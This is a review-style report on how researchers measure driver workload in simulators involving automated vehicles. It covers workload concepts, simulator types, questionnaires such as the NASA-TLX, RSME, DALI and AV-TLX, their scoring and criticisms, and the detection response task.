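# Measuring driver workload in simulators when people interact with automated vehicles

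## What driver workload means and whose workload is at issue

Driver workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that driving takes up. Researchers have measured it for decades, on roads and in driving simulators, because people start to make mistakes when a task needs more capacity than they have. Automated vehicles (AVs), whose software controls steering and speed for part or all of a trip, have led researchers to also ask how much mental work it takes to sit in an AV and supervise it, and how much it takes to drive an ordinary car near one.

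A motorway merge illustrates most of what makes workload hard to measure. A driver comes down an on-ramp at 80 km/h, nearly level with a car on the motorway. If both hold their speed, they will collide where the lanes join. The driver has a few seconds to judge the gap, guess whether the other car will yield and choose a speed.

Task demand is what this situation requires of any driver. It depends on the speeds, the gap and the length of the ramp. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) reduces the merge to little more than those quantities. Two participants approach a point where their lanes become one. Neither has right of way, and they control only the gas and brake pedals. The experimenters choose each car's starting position and speed so that the cars will crash if neither driver reacts. They time how long the pair takes to get off the collision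 course, and treat this "conflict resolution time" as a measure of how difficult the conflict was. The median was longest when neither car had a head start. The head start is only task demand, since the experimenters set it, while the resolution time also depends on what the drivers do. The resolution time is also a single measure for the pair, so two relaxed drivers and two frantic ones could both take three seconds.

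Workload is how much of a particular person's capacity a task's demands take up. Paxion, Galy and Berthelon (2014), in *Mental workload and driving*, trace much of the difference between people to practice. Experienced drivers hold their lane more or less automatically, while novices still have to attend to it, so the same merge takes up more of a novice's capacity. A busier scene does not always increase workload. Paxion and colleagues cite experiments in which lane markings, which add information and therefore count as added complexity, lowered drivers' workload ratings and steadied their driving.

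Effort is the capacity a driver chooses to invest. The driver on the ramp can work hard to get in front, or brake early and merge behind, which takes less thought. Any remaining capacity is spare and could go to a conversation or a navigation screen. Arousal, meaning general bodily activation, is separate. Workload can raise it, but so can fear, surprise or movement. After a near miss, for example, a driver's heart may pound for half a minute even though there is nothing left to work out.

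### Limited capacity and what happens at its edges

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of workload. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 68 of them in *Human Mental Workload*. Some describe the proportion of a person's capacity in use, and others the difference or ratio between the capacity a person has and what the task needs. This report uses the first kind and defines workload as a share of capacity. Longo and colleagues point out that a proportion makes little sense once a task needs more capacity than the person has. The definition is still useful because it covers increases in workload that occur when the task takes more capacity and those that occur when capacity shrinks, as it presumably does in a tired driver.

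Researchers also disagree about whether capacity is one pool or several. On the single-resource view, all mental activities draw on the same pool. Wickens's multiple resource theory divides capacity by sense (sight or hearing), by type of material (spatial or verbal) and by stage of processing, from perceiving to responding. Tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool. A map on a screen should therefore interfere more with the merging driver's task than a voice on the radio, because the driver's eyes are already busy. A description of how loaded the driver is must then specify which pool is running low.

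*The measurement of drivers' mental workload* (de Waard, 1996), a doctoral thesis from the University of Groningen, gives the most useful account of how demand, effort and performance are related. De Waard divides the range of demand into six regions. Before comparing the results of his group's driving studies, he assigned each condition to the region where he expected it to fall.

| Region | Demand | Effort | Driving performance | Where de Waard expected his conditions to fall |
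|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Very low, or the driver is drowsy or sedated | No longer keeps the driver alert | Poor | Legal levels of alcohol, or fatigue after 2.5 hours of driving (D to A1) |
| A1 | Low | Raised, to stay alert | Steady | As for D |
| A2 | Moderate | Low | Steady | Ordinary baseline driving |
| A3 | High | Raised, to keep up with the task | Steady | A combined motorway entrance and exit; a memory task by telephone on a quiet motorway |
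| B | Higher still | No longer enough | Getting worse | The same telephone task on a busy ring road (A3 to B) |
| C | Excessive | Overwhelmed | At its lowest | None |

Most driving happens in the three A regions, and performance is level across all of them. A researcher who records only lane-keeping will see no change between A2 and A3, although drivers in A3 are working much harder. Lane-keeping gets worse only in region B, where effort can no longer maintain it.

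Effort has the opposite problem because it rises on both sides of A2. In de Waard's studies, drivers reported more effort when they handled a car phone, and also when they had taken a sedating antihistamine before an otherwise ordinary drive. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high effort rating alone whether the demands on the driver were too high or the driver was drowsy.

Driving on an easy road can also be hard work. Paxion and colleagues attribute this to vigilance, because a driver on a long, monotonous motorway has to spend effort on staying awake and can become overloaded. Longo and colleagues describe malleable attentional resource theory, which holds that capacity itself shrinks when there is little to do, leaving too little available when something happens. Both would raise workload as a share of capacity, but they seem to differ on effort. A driver fighting off sleep should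 report a lot of it, while a driver whose capacity has shrunk might report hardly any. This difference matters for people who only have to watch a car drive itself.

### The driver inside and the driver outside

The supervising driver is the person inside an AV who monitors it or may have to take over from it. What this person must do depends on the level of automation, usually rated on the SAE (Society of Automotive Engineers) scale. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while the person keeps watching the road. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the person may stop watching but has to take control when the car issues a takeover request. Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation*, describe this change of role as a quick switch from "passenger behind the wheel" to driver. A person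 who is neither controlling the car nor monitoring the situation is "out of the loop" and has to work out what the traffic is doing before they can respond sensibly. In de Waard's terms, a supervising driver could go from region D to region B within seconds. Automation also makes workload harder to measure, since Meteier and colleagues note that steering and speed provide no evidence about the person while the software controls them.

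The encountering driver is the one in the ordinary car who meets the AV in traffic. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, argue that an AV could lower its user's workload while raising other people's. In the merge, someone still has to settle who goes first. If the AV hesitates, or changes speed in a way no human would, the driver on the ramp has more guessing to do, even though the AV's user has less to do. This is a hypothesis about some AVs, and an AV that yielded early and obviously might make the merge easier than a human driver would.

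Developers could in principle measure drivers' workload. Many of them now build interaction-aware controllers, AV software that predicts how a human driver will respond to its moves and plans accordingly. But Scarì and colleagues found that the papers introducing these controllers mostly report speed profiles, safety margins and computing time, often from tests with simulated drivers, which have no workload to measure.

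A supervising driver also knows that the car is automated, while an encountering driver may not. Scarì and colleagues used this in their merging experiment by telling participants that they would meet only each other, then putting an AV in half of the trials. Participants had no reason to bring in their opinions of AVs, so any difference between the trials had to come from how the AV drove.

### What workload is easily confused with

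A driver who has just met an AV at a merge may feel unsafe, distrust the AV or have lost track of it. Any of these can occur with or without high workload.

Perceived safety is how safe the driver feels. Trust is the driver's willingness to rely on the AV to behave as it should. Situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defines it, has three steps: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what it will do next. A driver who never notices the car on the motorway has very little situation awareness, but may well feel safe and have almost no workload until the last second. Another driver may follow every movement of the other car but have to work hard to do so. Scarì and colleagues suggest that people who trust the technology less might report higher workload. A study could show this only by measuring trust and workload separately.

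Workload overlaps with stress and fear more in how it is measured than in how it is defined. Scarì and colleagues list heart rate, heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats) and eye movements as measures of workload. Under psychological safety, they also list heart rate, its variability and gaze as signs of stress and fear. Both uses have support in the literature. A jump in heart rate as the AV pulls alongside could therefore be a sign of hard thinking or of fright, and heart rate alone is not enough to tell which.

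### Why simulators, and which kind

Many researchers have filmed real merges, but Siebinga and colleagues give two reasons for using a simulator. Cameras on helicopters or tall buildings record only positions, so researchers have to reconstruct speeds and accelerations and cannot see the drivers' pedal inputs. Researchers also cannot control where the two cars start on a real motorway. In the simulator, nine pairs of drivers went through eleven combinations of starting positions and speeds, ten times each. Those 990 merges produced 28 collisions, after each of which the drivers had to wait 20 seconds.

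Driving simulators range from very simple static mock-ups to very sophisticated machines, according to Nilsson's *Contributions and limitations of simulator studies to driver behaviour research*. A desktop simulator, at the cheap end, is a screen with a game wheel and pedals. Siebinga and colleagues used one that showed the road from above. In a fixed-base simulator, the driver sits in a seat or car body that stays still while the road moves past on screens. This kind suits long, uneventful rides, and Meteier and colleagues used one to study 90 people during 25 minutes of automated driving. A moving-base simulator also shifts or tilts the driver to imitate the forces of braking and cornering. Nilsson prefers this kind for studying the complete driving task, along with a wide-angle view and a full model of the vehicle. A virtual-reality headset doesn't provide motion, but it lets the driver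 look all the way round, which matters at a merge because the other car is often beside or behind. Some headsets have built-in eye trackers.

In a coupled simulator, two or more people drive in the same virtual traffic and react to each other. Siebinga and colleagues' experiment used desktop screens for this, and Scarì and colleagues' used headsets. Earlier laboratory work on merging had fixed one side of the encounter in advance. In one experiment participants watched videos and chose a reaction, and in another they drove near a car with predetermined movements. A scripted car behaves the same way for everybody, which makes participants easier to compare, but it cannot respond when the participant speeds up, so it removes part of the task when the mental work consists of negotiating.

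The safety of a simulator is also a drawback. Longo and colleagues point out that people are more likely to see a threat in a real task, and may take the same event in a simulator as a challenge. Comparisons of the two have found clear differences in bodily responses. Drivers who know that a crash only means waiting 20 seconds may merge differently than they would on a road where a crash could kill them.

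### What a good measure has to do

Paxion and colleagues list seven criteria for workload measures. The criteria come from earlier work on questionnaires but apply equally well to a heart monitor. The first is sensitivity, which means that the score changes when the task gets harder. De Waard's regions explain why a measure can be sensitive in some regions but not in others. Lane-keeping, for example, does not distinguish A2 from A3. Selectivity means that the score responds only to mental demands, which is a problem for measures that also respond to fear or body movement. Diagnosticity means that the score shows what kind of load has changed, for instance whether a merge was hard because it was visually demanding or because time was short.

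Intrusiveness is the extent to which measuring disturbs the driving. In two of de Waard's motorway studies, drivers in one condition wore head-mounted eye-tracking equipment. It narrowed their field of view, so they had to turn their heads more, and de Waard acknowledged that the equipment itself may have added to their workload. Scarì and colleagues had participants press buttons on the steering wheel throughout the merge to report how safe they felt. They describe this method as non-invasive but also warn in the same paper that such input devices can distract. Pressing a button still takes a little capacity during the merge, when the driver has the least to spare.

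A reliable measure gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed. In 2014 Paxion and colleagues knew of no study showing that the questionnaires most common in driving research were reliable. Their two remaining criteria are how much time and equipment the measure needs and whether participants accept it as sensible.

Measuring workload during a merge requires fine time resolution. Paxion and colleagues observe that a questionnaire filled in afterwards cannot track changes in workload during the task. Some bodily signals are also slow. Meteier and colleagues could tell with 95% accuracy whether a person in their simulator was doing a demanding verbal task or only monitoring the road, but their best results came from four-minute stretches of breathing and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. That is short enough for a long automated ride, but a merge in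 Siebinga and colleagues' study lasted about 16 seconds.

A measure can meet all of these requirements and still leave doubt about whether it tracks workload, since nobody can observe workload directly. Researchers usually respond by checking convergent validity, which means that measures of the same thing should change together. If a tighter gap raises drivers' workload ratings and also slows their responses to a second task, each result makes the other more believable. When two workload measures respond differently to the same change, researchers call it a dissociation. Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when something other than workload could have changed both. Fear, for example, could affect both frustration ratings and heart rate.

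A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as real driving, and relative validity if it ranks conditions in the same order. The review chapter *Simulator Validity* concludes that driving in simulators approximates driving on the road but does not exactly replicate it, so relative validity is the more realistic hope. For example, when de Waard and a colleague had the same people do the same task in traffic and in a simulator, the drivers rated the simulator as taking more effort. A workload score from a simulator is therefore a poor guide to what the same merge would score on a motorway. Simulator scores can still be good evidence that one merge is harder than another if the simulator adds about the same load to both. That is doubtful when one merge depends more on something simulators reproduce badly, such as judging the speed of a car seen from the corner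 of the eye.

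## Questionnaires that ask drivers to rate their workload

Asking the driver is the simplest way to find out how hard a merge was. A questionnaire needs no sensors and, if filled in afterwards, doesn't disturb the merge. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, argued in 1988 that ratings "may come closest to tapping the essence of mental workload", since no other measure records what the task was like for the person doing it. They also saw the main difficulty, which is that there is no "actual" workload to check a rating against, and people rarely put numbers on how loaded they feel.

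### The NASA-TLX and its two scores

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), introduced by Hart and Staveland, is now by far the most common workload questionnaire. A group at the NASA Ames Research Center developed it over three years, through more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. An earlier version had nine scales. According to NASA's manual, nine were too many to use in a simulator, and several were irrelevant to workload or redundant. For example, the stress scale overlapped with the frustration scale.

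Each of the six remaining scales is a line with 20 equal intervals. After the task, the participant marks a point on each line, which gives a score from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The table shows how this works for an invented driver who has just merged.

| Item | What the driver rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, looking, searching | 70 | 5 | 350 |
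| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of events | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | How hard the driver had to work, mentally and physically | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Frustration | Feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the goals of the task, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 20 | 0 | 0 |

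The weights come from a second step, in which the driver sees all fifteen pairs of the six items and picks the item in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. An item's weight is the number of times the driver picked it, from 0 to 5. This driver picked mental demand every time it came up and never picked physical demand. The weights always add up to 15, so the weighted score is 850 divided by 15, or 56.7.

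Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, called the raw TLX. The raw score here is 270 divided by 6, or 45. A driver who gave the same six ratings but ranked the items in the opposite order would get a weighted score of 33.3. A paper that reports "a NASA-TLX score of 45" therefore needs to specify whether the score is raw or weighted. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes leaving out the weights as the most common change to the procedure, which makes publications hard to compare.

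NASA introduced weights because people mean different things by workload. Some think mainly of time pressure, while others feel that the workload must have been low if they did well. Hart and Staveland tested the weighted score on six men doing thirteen kinds of task. It generally varied less from person to person than a single rating of overall workload, and it responded more to changes in difficulty. This is a good reason to ask six questions instead of one, but it is only weak support for the weights, because the weighted score was not compared with the raw average. De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, cites several studies in which weighted and raw scores correlated highly, which suggests that the extra two minutes spent on weighting are wasted. He also cites researchers who value the weights because they help identify where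 the workload came from.

Researchers who collect weights need a new set for each kind of task, but not for each version of a task. Merges with different gaps are presumably versions of one task, while watching an AV drive and taking over from it seem more like two kinds of task.

The line for the performance item runs from good on the left to poor on the right, so that a high number means high load. NASA's manual warned that this order had confused people. If the driver in the table read the line the wrong way round and marked 70 instead of 30, the raw TLX would rise from 45 to 51.7 even though the merge was the same.

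The form also affects the ratings. In one of Hart and Staveland's studies, ratings on a computer averaged 7 points higher than ratings on paper, although the pattern across tasks was nearly identical. De Winter points out that NASA has distributed one version with lines from "low" to "high" and another with lines from "very low" to "very high". NASA's rule for paper forms is to round a mark between two ticks up to the next tick, which adds 2.5 points on average if people mark the line at random. *Design Matters* (2025) and a University of Virginia thesis by Taylor, *Tipping the Scales*, treat such differences in layout and rounding as a possible source of bias. Their effects should largely cancel out when the same people use the same form in every condition, but they remain when a researcher compares scores from different laboratories.

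Hart and Staveland assessed reliability by repeating that study after four weeks, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the first and second ratings. Paxion and colleagues knew of no such evidence for driving, and this result doesn't fully provide it, because the tasks were target acquisition, grammatical reasoning and keeping an unstable display under control.

### Shorter scales and scales for driving

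The Rating Scale Mental Effort (RSME) is a single line from 0 to 150. Nine labels mark levels of effort along the line so that different people use it in the same way. For example, "not effortful" is at 2, "rather effortful" at 58 and "awfully effortful" at 113.

In *Detecting Short Periods of Elevated Workload*, Verwey and Veltman tested workload ratings on a real motorway in 1996. Twelve men drove an instrumented Volvo in the right-hand lane at 80 to 90 km/h. For periods of 10, 30 or 60 seconds, they also counted target letters in a stream of speech or how often a set of lights formed an L. Right after each period, they rated their workload on the Rating Scale Mental Effort (RSME) and the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, which uses three-point ratings of time pressure, effort and stress. The ratings detected the added workload even in the 10-second periods. Verwey and Veltman did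 not test shorter periods because they thought their measures would miss peaks of less than 10 seconds.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants drivers to rate merges, which took about 16 seconds in Siebinga and colleagues' simulator. But the Dutch drivers had an easier rating task. A voice announced each period, the extra load was fairly constant throughout, and the drivers knew exactly which seconds to rate. A driver who rates a merge has to decide when it began, and the hard part may have lasted only three or four seconds.

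Rating workload on a single scale, as in the Rating Scale Mental Effort (RSME), may work almost as well as rating it on six, as in the NASA-TLX. Verwey and Veltman cite a review that found little advantage for scales with several dimensions. De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, cite a comparison in which the RSME was more sensitive than the NASA-TLX. However, the RSME measures effort, which in de Waard's studies rose with drowsiness as well as with demand.

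The Driving Activity Load Index (DALI), from 2008, keeps the six-part format of the NASA-TLX but replaces most of the items, dropping physical demand, performance and frustration. Drivers rate effort of attention, visual demand, auditory demand, temporal demand, interference (from doing something else while driving) and situational stress, and the score is the unweighted average. Separate items for visual and auditory demand fit the idea that people have several pools of mental capacity, so the DALI could in principle show that a merge was hard because there was too much to look at. Researchers need to report the six ratings separately to show this, since the average hides which kind of demand was high.

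In *A subjective one-item measure based on NASA-TLX to assess cognitive workload*, von Janczewski, Kraus and colleagues (2022) wanted a quick scale, clear to non-experts, for the load that in-car information systems place on drivers. None of the eleven existing instruments they checked met all their requirements, so they built a single item from the mental demand scale of the NASA-TLX. Across three experiments with 107 participants in total, the item distinguished between levels of cognitive load, including levels well below critical.

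Hart and Staveland's data make mental demand a sensible choice. Mental demand and effort each correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings of overall workload, while performance correlated at only 0.46. However, von Janczewski and colleagues validated their item for screens and menus. It is unclear whether it works as well when the load comes from guessing what another driver will do, though there is no obvious reason why it shouldn't.

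### A questionnaire for people inside automated vehicles

All of these scales assume that the person is driving. Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025) designed a scale for Level 3 automation in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*. They collected possible sources of load from earlier research and discussed them with seven experts in three sessions. Nine other experts judged the draft questions for necessity, relevance and clarity. The draft had 23 questions and the final version has 19, which people answer on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

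The questions fall into eight subscales:

- physical demand
- frustration
- personal performance
- contextual stress
- temporal demand
- visual, vocal and tactile demands
- high-level interaction (for example, how transparent the car's decisions are)
- safety concerns

Researchers can also split the questions into seven about takeovers and thirteen about automated driving, with one question in both groups.

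Mosaferchi and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 25 students at the University of Salerno, only two of whom had used an AV on a real road. Each spent 15 minutes in a moving simulator, alternating between three automated stretches and three manual ones. During the automated stretches, they worked on a Rubik's cube puzzle on a tablet. The drive included sunshine, night, tunnels and fog, and the warning before a takeover varied from five seconds to a minute. After leaving the simulator, the students filled in the AV-TLX once and then the NASA-TLX.

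The answers to different items were consistent with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this consistency) of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Total scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.6, but with only 25 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.80. The physical and frustration subscales correlated with their NASA-TLX counterparts at just under 0.6, but the correlations for performance and temporal demand were practically zero.

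Mosaferchi and colleagues attribute the zeros to the wording of the items. The AV-TLX temporal item is about having enough time to take over, while the NASA-TLX item is about time pressure during the whole drive. The performance items are about concentrating on personal activities and taking back control without strain. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that subscales with almost the same name are not interchangeable.

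A bigger limitation is that each student gave one set of answers for the whole drive, so the same answers covered a takeover with five seconds' warning and one with a minute's warning. The study therefore couldn't test whether the questionnaire was sensitive to differences in workload. An alpha of 0.86 doesn't show this either, since people could answer the 19 questions consistently and still give the same answers after an easy drive.

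The mean AV-TLX and NASA-TLX scores look similar partly because of how the AV-TLX score was converted. Mosaferchi and colleagues divide the mean AV-TLX score of 3.17 by 7 to get 45 out of 100, about 3 points above the mean raw TLX of 41.8. But the lowest possible answer is 1, not 0, so a student who reported the least possible load on every question would still score 14. If the lowest answer counts as zero, the conversion becomes (3.17 − 1) / 6, which gives 36, about 6 points below the NASA-TLX. Neither gap is large enough to be alarming.

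Researchers who use the questionnaire should also check its scoring key. The published key marks most of the statements that describe high load, such as physical discomfort during a takeover, for reverse scoring. Strong agreement then counts as 1 instead of 7, and a high total means low load. The published results can't have been scored this way, because the total would then correlate negatively with the NASA-TLX. The key also marks one statement that describes low load, about well-designed vocal interactions. Researchers who want high scores to mean high load should reverse only the statements that describe low load.

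Some of the questions measure more than workload. One is about whether trusting the car's sensors lowered the driver's mental load. A student who had an easy drive but didn't trust the sensors would presumably disagree, and that answer would count as load. Another is about "long journeys", which is hard to answer after 15 minutes in a simulator. The total is probably a mixture of workload, trust and satisfaction with the car's design. That may be useful to a manufacturer, but it makes a high score hard to interpret.

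### Do ratings measure something real?

In a 2014 critique, De Winter counted how often documents in Google Scholar mentioned each of 22 workload questionnaires. The number for the NASA-TLX rose from 49 in 1985–1988 to 2,966 in 2009–2012, when the RSME had 99 and the DALI 14. He found no sign that the NASA-TLX had become dominant because it was better. Problems such as the confusing performance item had persisted since 1986. In his view, researchers use the scale mostly because other researchers do, and workload has become practically synonymous with a NASA-TLX score.

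He doesn't conclude that people should stop using it. He argues that the measuring procedure defines workload, which is not a property the driver has independently of measurement, as a rock has mass. In his view, a score is useful if it predicts something, such as errors, and it is a mistake to ask whether it captures "true" workload.

De Waard and Lewis-Evans accept much of this in their reply. They agree that nobody can measure mental capacity as a volume and that workload is a working concept, but they object to reducing the concept to one questionnaire. Drivers may be unable to report all of the effort that keeps their performance steady, because some of it is not conscious. They also share Paxion and colleagues' objection that one rating can't track changes during the task. Culture can also affect ratings, because in some countries it is harder to admit to having tried hard. They want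 researchers to combine ratings with measures of performance and, where possible, bodily signals. They argue that these measures need not correlate, because if they did, one of them would be enough.

That last argument is only half convincing. Disagreement between measures can reveal a driver's strategy, for example when steady driving goes with high effort ratings. It can also mean that the measures are only weakly related, and de Waard and Lewis-Evans don't explain how to tell these cases apart. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) take the second possibility seriously. They suggest either using each measure for whatever it predicts, or treating ratings as a measure of how people think they are coping, which may be only loosely related to their brain activity.

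Matthews and colleagues give the example of a simulator study in which drivers reported less effort on wider lanes even though they drove considerably faster. They presume that the extra speed took more effort, which the ratings did not capture. But the wider lanes may have reduced effort more than the higher speed increased it, in which case the ratings were accurate. Without an independent measure of effort, we can't tell which explanation is correct.

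A workload rating is useful even if it reflects only the driver's perception. Hart and Staveland note that people who believe they are overloaded may drop tasks or lower their standards, even when objective demands are low. A driver who finds merging with AVs exhausting may start braking early for all of them.

The two positions also lead to similar advice on using ratings. De Waard and Lewis-Evans hold that a study that uses only ratings should compare conditions only within the same people, because the scales have no absolute reference point. Hart and Staveland had likewise found that people give the same task widely different ratings but rank tasks quite consistently. Ratings can support the claim that one merge was harder than another for most drivers, but not the claim that a merge has a workload of 60.

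*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) raises a separate objection to the overall score, based on its level of measurement. Averaging is a problem if ratings show only order, so that 60 is more than 40 and 40 is more than 20, but the two gaps need not be equal. Suppose a driver rates one merge 80 for mental demand and 20 for frustration, and rates another 45 for both. The first merge averages 50 and the second 45, so the first looks harder. But if only the order matters, both 45s could be replaced with 60s, which still lie between 20 and 80. The second merge would then average 60 and look harder.

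The best answers to this objection were published before it was raised. Hart and Staveland acknowledged in 1988 that the steps on their rating scale might not be equal, but defended the ratings because they reliably followed changes in the tasks. De Winter's view of measurement supports them, since it allows any calculation that yields useful predictions. The rule against averaging ordered categories goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Williams writes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that many researchers who learn such rules remain confused about whether to follow them rigidly.

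The practical defence is strong when a score has a record of predicting something, but weaker for a new comparison, such as merging with an AV versus merging with a human, where nobody yet knows what a difference of 5 points predicts. Researchers who study how people use computers are also discussing the scale. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, by Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, reviews the issues that human factors researchers have raised about defining and measuring mental workload.

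Reporting the six ratings separately removes much of the problem with averaging them. If a driver rates one merge higher than another on every item, that merge counts as harder however the points on the scale are spaced. The spacing matters when some items go up and others go down, but in that case the average is not very informative.

### Rating a merge that lasts a few seconds

A driver who fills in a questionnaire after a merge rates the workload from memory. Hart and Staveland describe how each moment's experience is replaced by the next, so a later rating can draw only on what the person retained. Matthews and colleagues add that peaks of workload, and departures from the workload people expected, can have a disproportionate influence. Two seconds of alarm when the other car suddenly accelerates may therefore outweigh ten seconds of steady judgement. The end of the merge, when the driver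 usually finds out who goes first, is also freshest in memory.

The outcome of an encounter can affect how drivers rate their workload. According to NASA's instructions to participants, some people infer that their workload was low because they did well, and the performance item asks everyone to consider how well they did. A driver who squeezed in ahead of the other car and one who had to brake may have done the same amount of thinking but give different ratings. The frustration item can also reflect feelings about the other car, because its definition includes feeling insecure, stressed and annoyed. A driver who briefly felt unsafe, or who thought the other car was rude, can truthfully give a high rating without having had much to work out.

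Earlier merges influence the rating too. Hart and Staveland think people rate a task's workload by comparing it with similar tasks they remember, and doubt that people have a fixed scale. They think ratings may therefore depend on whether drivers go from easy to hard versions of a task or from hard to easy. An average merge after three near misses will probably seem easy. Researchers can vary the order between drivers and let everyone experience an easy and a hard merge before the first rating.

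Watching a replay can help drivers remember their workload. NASA's manual reports that in two simulation studies, little information was lost when people gave their ratings later while watching a reconstruction of what they had done. A driving simulator already stores the data needed for a replay, and the experimenter could pause it before, during and after the conflict to ask for ratings. However, the driver would already know how the merge turned out.

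Time also limits how often drivers can rate their workload. The six NASA-TLX ratings take just under a minute. In Siebinga and colleagues' experiment, each driver went through 110 merges, so collecting the ratings after every merge could have added almost two hours per driver. A single item takes a few seconds. Researchers can also give the full questionnaire once after a block of merges, but the result is informative only if all the merges in the block are of the same kind.

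For drivers who encounter an automated vehicle, the most useful items are mental demand and temporal demand. Mental demand covers looking, deciding and predicting, most of what a merge requires, and temporal demand covers the time pressure of a closing gap. Effort is worth including because a driver can choose to negotiate or drop back. Frustration is also worth asking about, but it should be reported separately from the workload score.

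The TLX performance rating is ambiguous unless the experimenter defines success, which could mean getting in front, avoiding a crash or merging smoothly. Physical demand contributes little when drivers only press two pedals, and including it dilutes the average. If a harder merge raises mental demand by 12 points and changes nothing else, the raw TLX, which averages six ratings, rises by only 2. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) addresses a similar concern for pilots, examining whether dimensions that matter less in a simulator can be dropped without making the scale less valid.

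Visual demand, from the DALI, would be a good addition, especially in a headset study where drivers have to look over their shoulders. Auditory demand and interference have little to do with a merge unless the driver is also on the phone. The AV-TLX is not directly useful, because its questions are about the car the person is sitting in. However, its questions on transparency and driving style suggest a question missing from the other scales, about how clear it was what the other car was going to do. Researchers would have to report the answer separately, as uncertainty rather than workload, because a driver can be very unsure about the other car but have almost nothing left to think about after deciding to brake and let it go first.

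## Added tasks and driving performance as signs of workload

A rating collected after a merge depends on the driver's memory. To measure workload during the merge, researchers can give the driver a second task and record how well the driver does it. A merge that takes up more of the driver's capacity leaves less for the second task, so the driver should do that task more slowly or less accurately.

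*Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* (Boehm, Matzke and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions of the theory behind this method. One is the single-resource view, in which both tasks share a pool of capacity. In the other, the tasks take turns because a central step in thinking can handle only one at a time. Either way, the method works only if the two tasks compete for the same capacity. The driver must also keep putting driving first, because someone who neglects a merge to do well on the second task will seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

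### The detection response task

In the detection response task, the driver presses a button in response to each of a series of simple signals. The signal can be a small red light on a stalk attached to the driver's head, a light or on-screen object at a fixed place ahead, or a vibration on the skin. *Road vehicles* (2016), ISO 17488, is the international standard for the task, and ISO confirmed it in April 2025.

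Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, warn that drivers can miss a fixed light just because they have turned their head or are checking a mirror. Drivers do both at a merge, so a head-mounted light or a vibration is a better choice. Stojmenova and Sodnik also describe a version with a tone, which the standard does not include. People respond fastest to sounds and slowest to lights, so researchers should not compare response times between versions.

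Signals come at random intervals of 3 to 5 seconds, and each lasts up to a second. A press counts as a hit if it comes between 100 milliseconds and 2.5 seconds after the signal starts. An earlier press is premature, and a signal with no press within 2.5 seconds is a miss. Suppose a driver gets 20 signals, presses prematurely once, misses three and hits 16. The hit rate leaves out the premature press, so it is 16 out of 19, or 84%. The average response time covers only the 16 hits. Researchers need both scores, because a driver who misses the signals at the hardest moments can still have a fast average.

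ISO designed the detection response task to measure the load from activities such as making phone calls and using menus. Participants drive the same simulated route with and without the phone call, responding to signals both times, and the difference in their responses measures the effect of the call. The standard does not cover the demands of controlling the car, although it allows researchers to adapt the method for that purpose. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), a newer standard that combines the detection response task with a driving-like task, also excludes those demands. A researcher who compares merges is therefore adapting the method and has to choose a baseline, such as the same ramp with no other car.

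A driver may respond slowly because they have less capacity left or because they are being more cautious. *Cognitive Workload Measurement and Modeling Under Divided Attention* (Castro, Strayer and colleagues, 2019) uses a model in which a person gathers evidence that a signal has appeared, at an average rate *v*, and presses the button when the evidence reaches a threshold *b*. The average response time is *b*/*v* plus a fixed time for sensing the signal and moving the finger. With invented values of *b* = 1, *v* = 4 per second and a fixed time of 0.2 seconds, the average is 0.45 seconds. If the rate falls to 3.2 per second, the average rises to 0.51 seconds. It rises by the same amount if the rate stays at 4 but greater caution raises the threshold to 1.25.

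Researchers can distinguish reduced capacity (a lower rate of evidence accumulation) from extra caution (a higher response threshold) because a lower rate spreads response times out more. Castro and colleagues found that reduced capacity and some extra caution both slowed responses when people counted backwards in threes during a driving-like task. Fitting a model that estimates the rate and threshold takes many responses per person, more than researchers can collect during a few merges.

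Slow responses are even harder to interpret when the person is supervising an AV. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Biondi, 2024) describes several studies that found slower responses during automated driving. Biondi's team took this as a sign of low workload and fading vigilance, while others took it as a sign of high workload. The response times fit both explanations, so Biondi recommends collecting other evidence, such as ratings or brain activity.

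### Twenty responses from ten merges

Signals come every four seconds on average, so an eight-second merge contains about two. If signals and merges are timed independently, five merges in six will contain exactly two signals and the rest will contain one or three. Ten merges yield about twenty signals and at most that many responses. Some of those responses may come after the merge has ended, because drivers have up to 2.5 seconds to answer a signal.

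Twenty responses give only a rough estimate for one driver. If the driver's response times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the standard error of the average is about 45 milliseconds for twenty responses and about 140 milliseconds for the two responses from a single merge. One extra miss in twenty lowers the hit rate by 5 percentage points.

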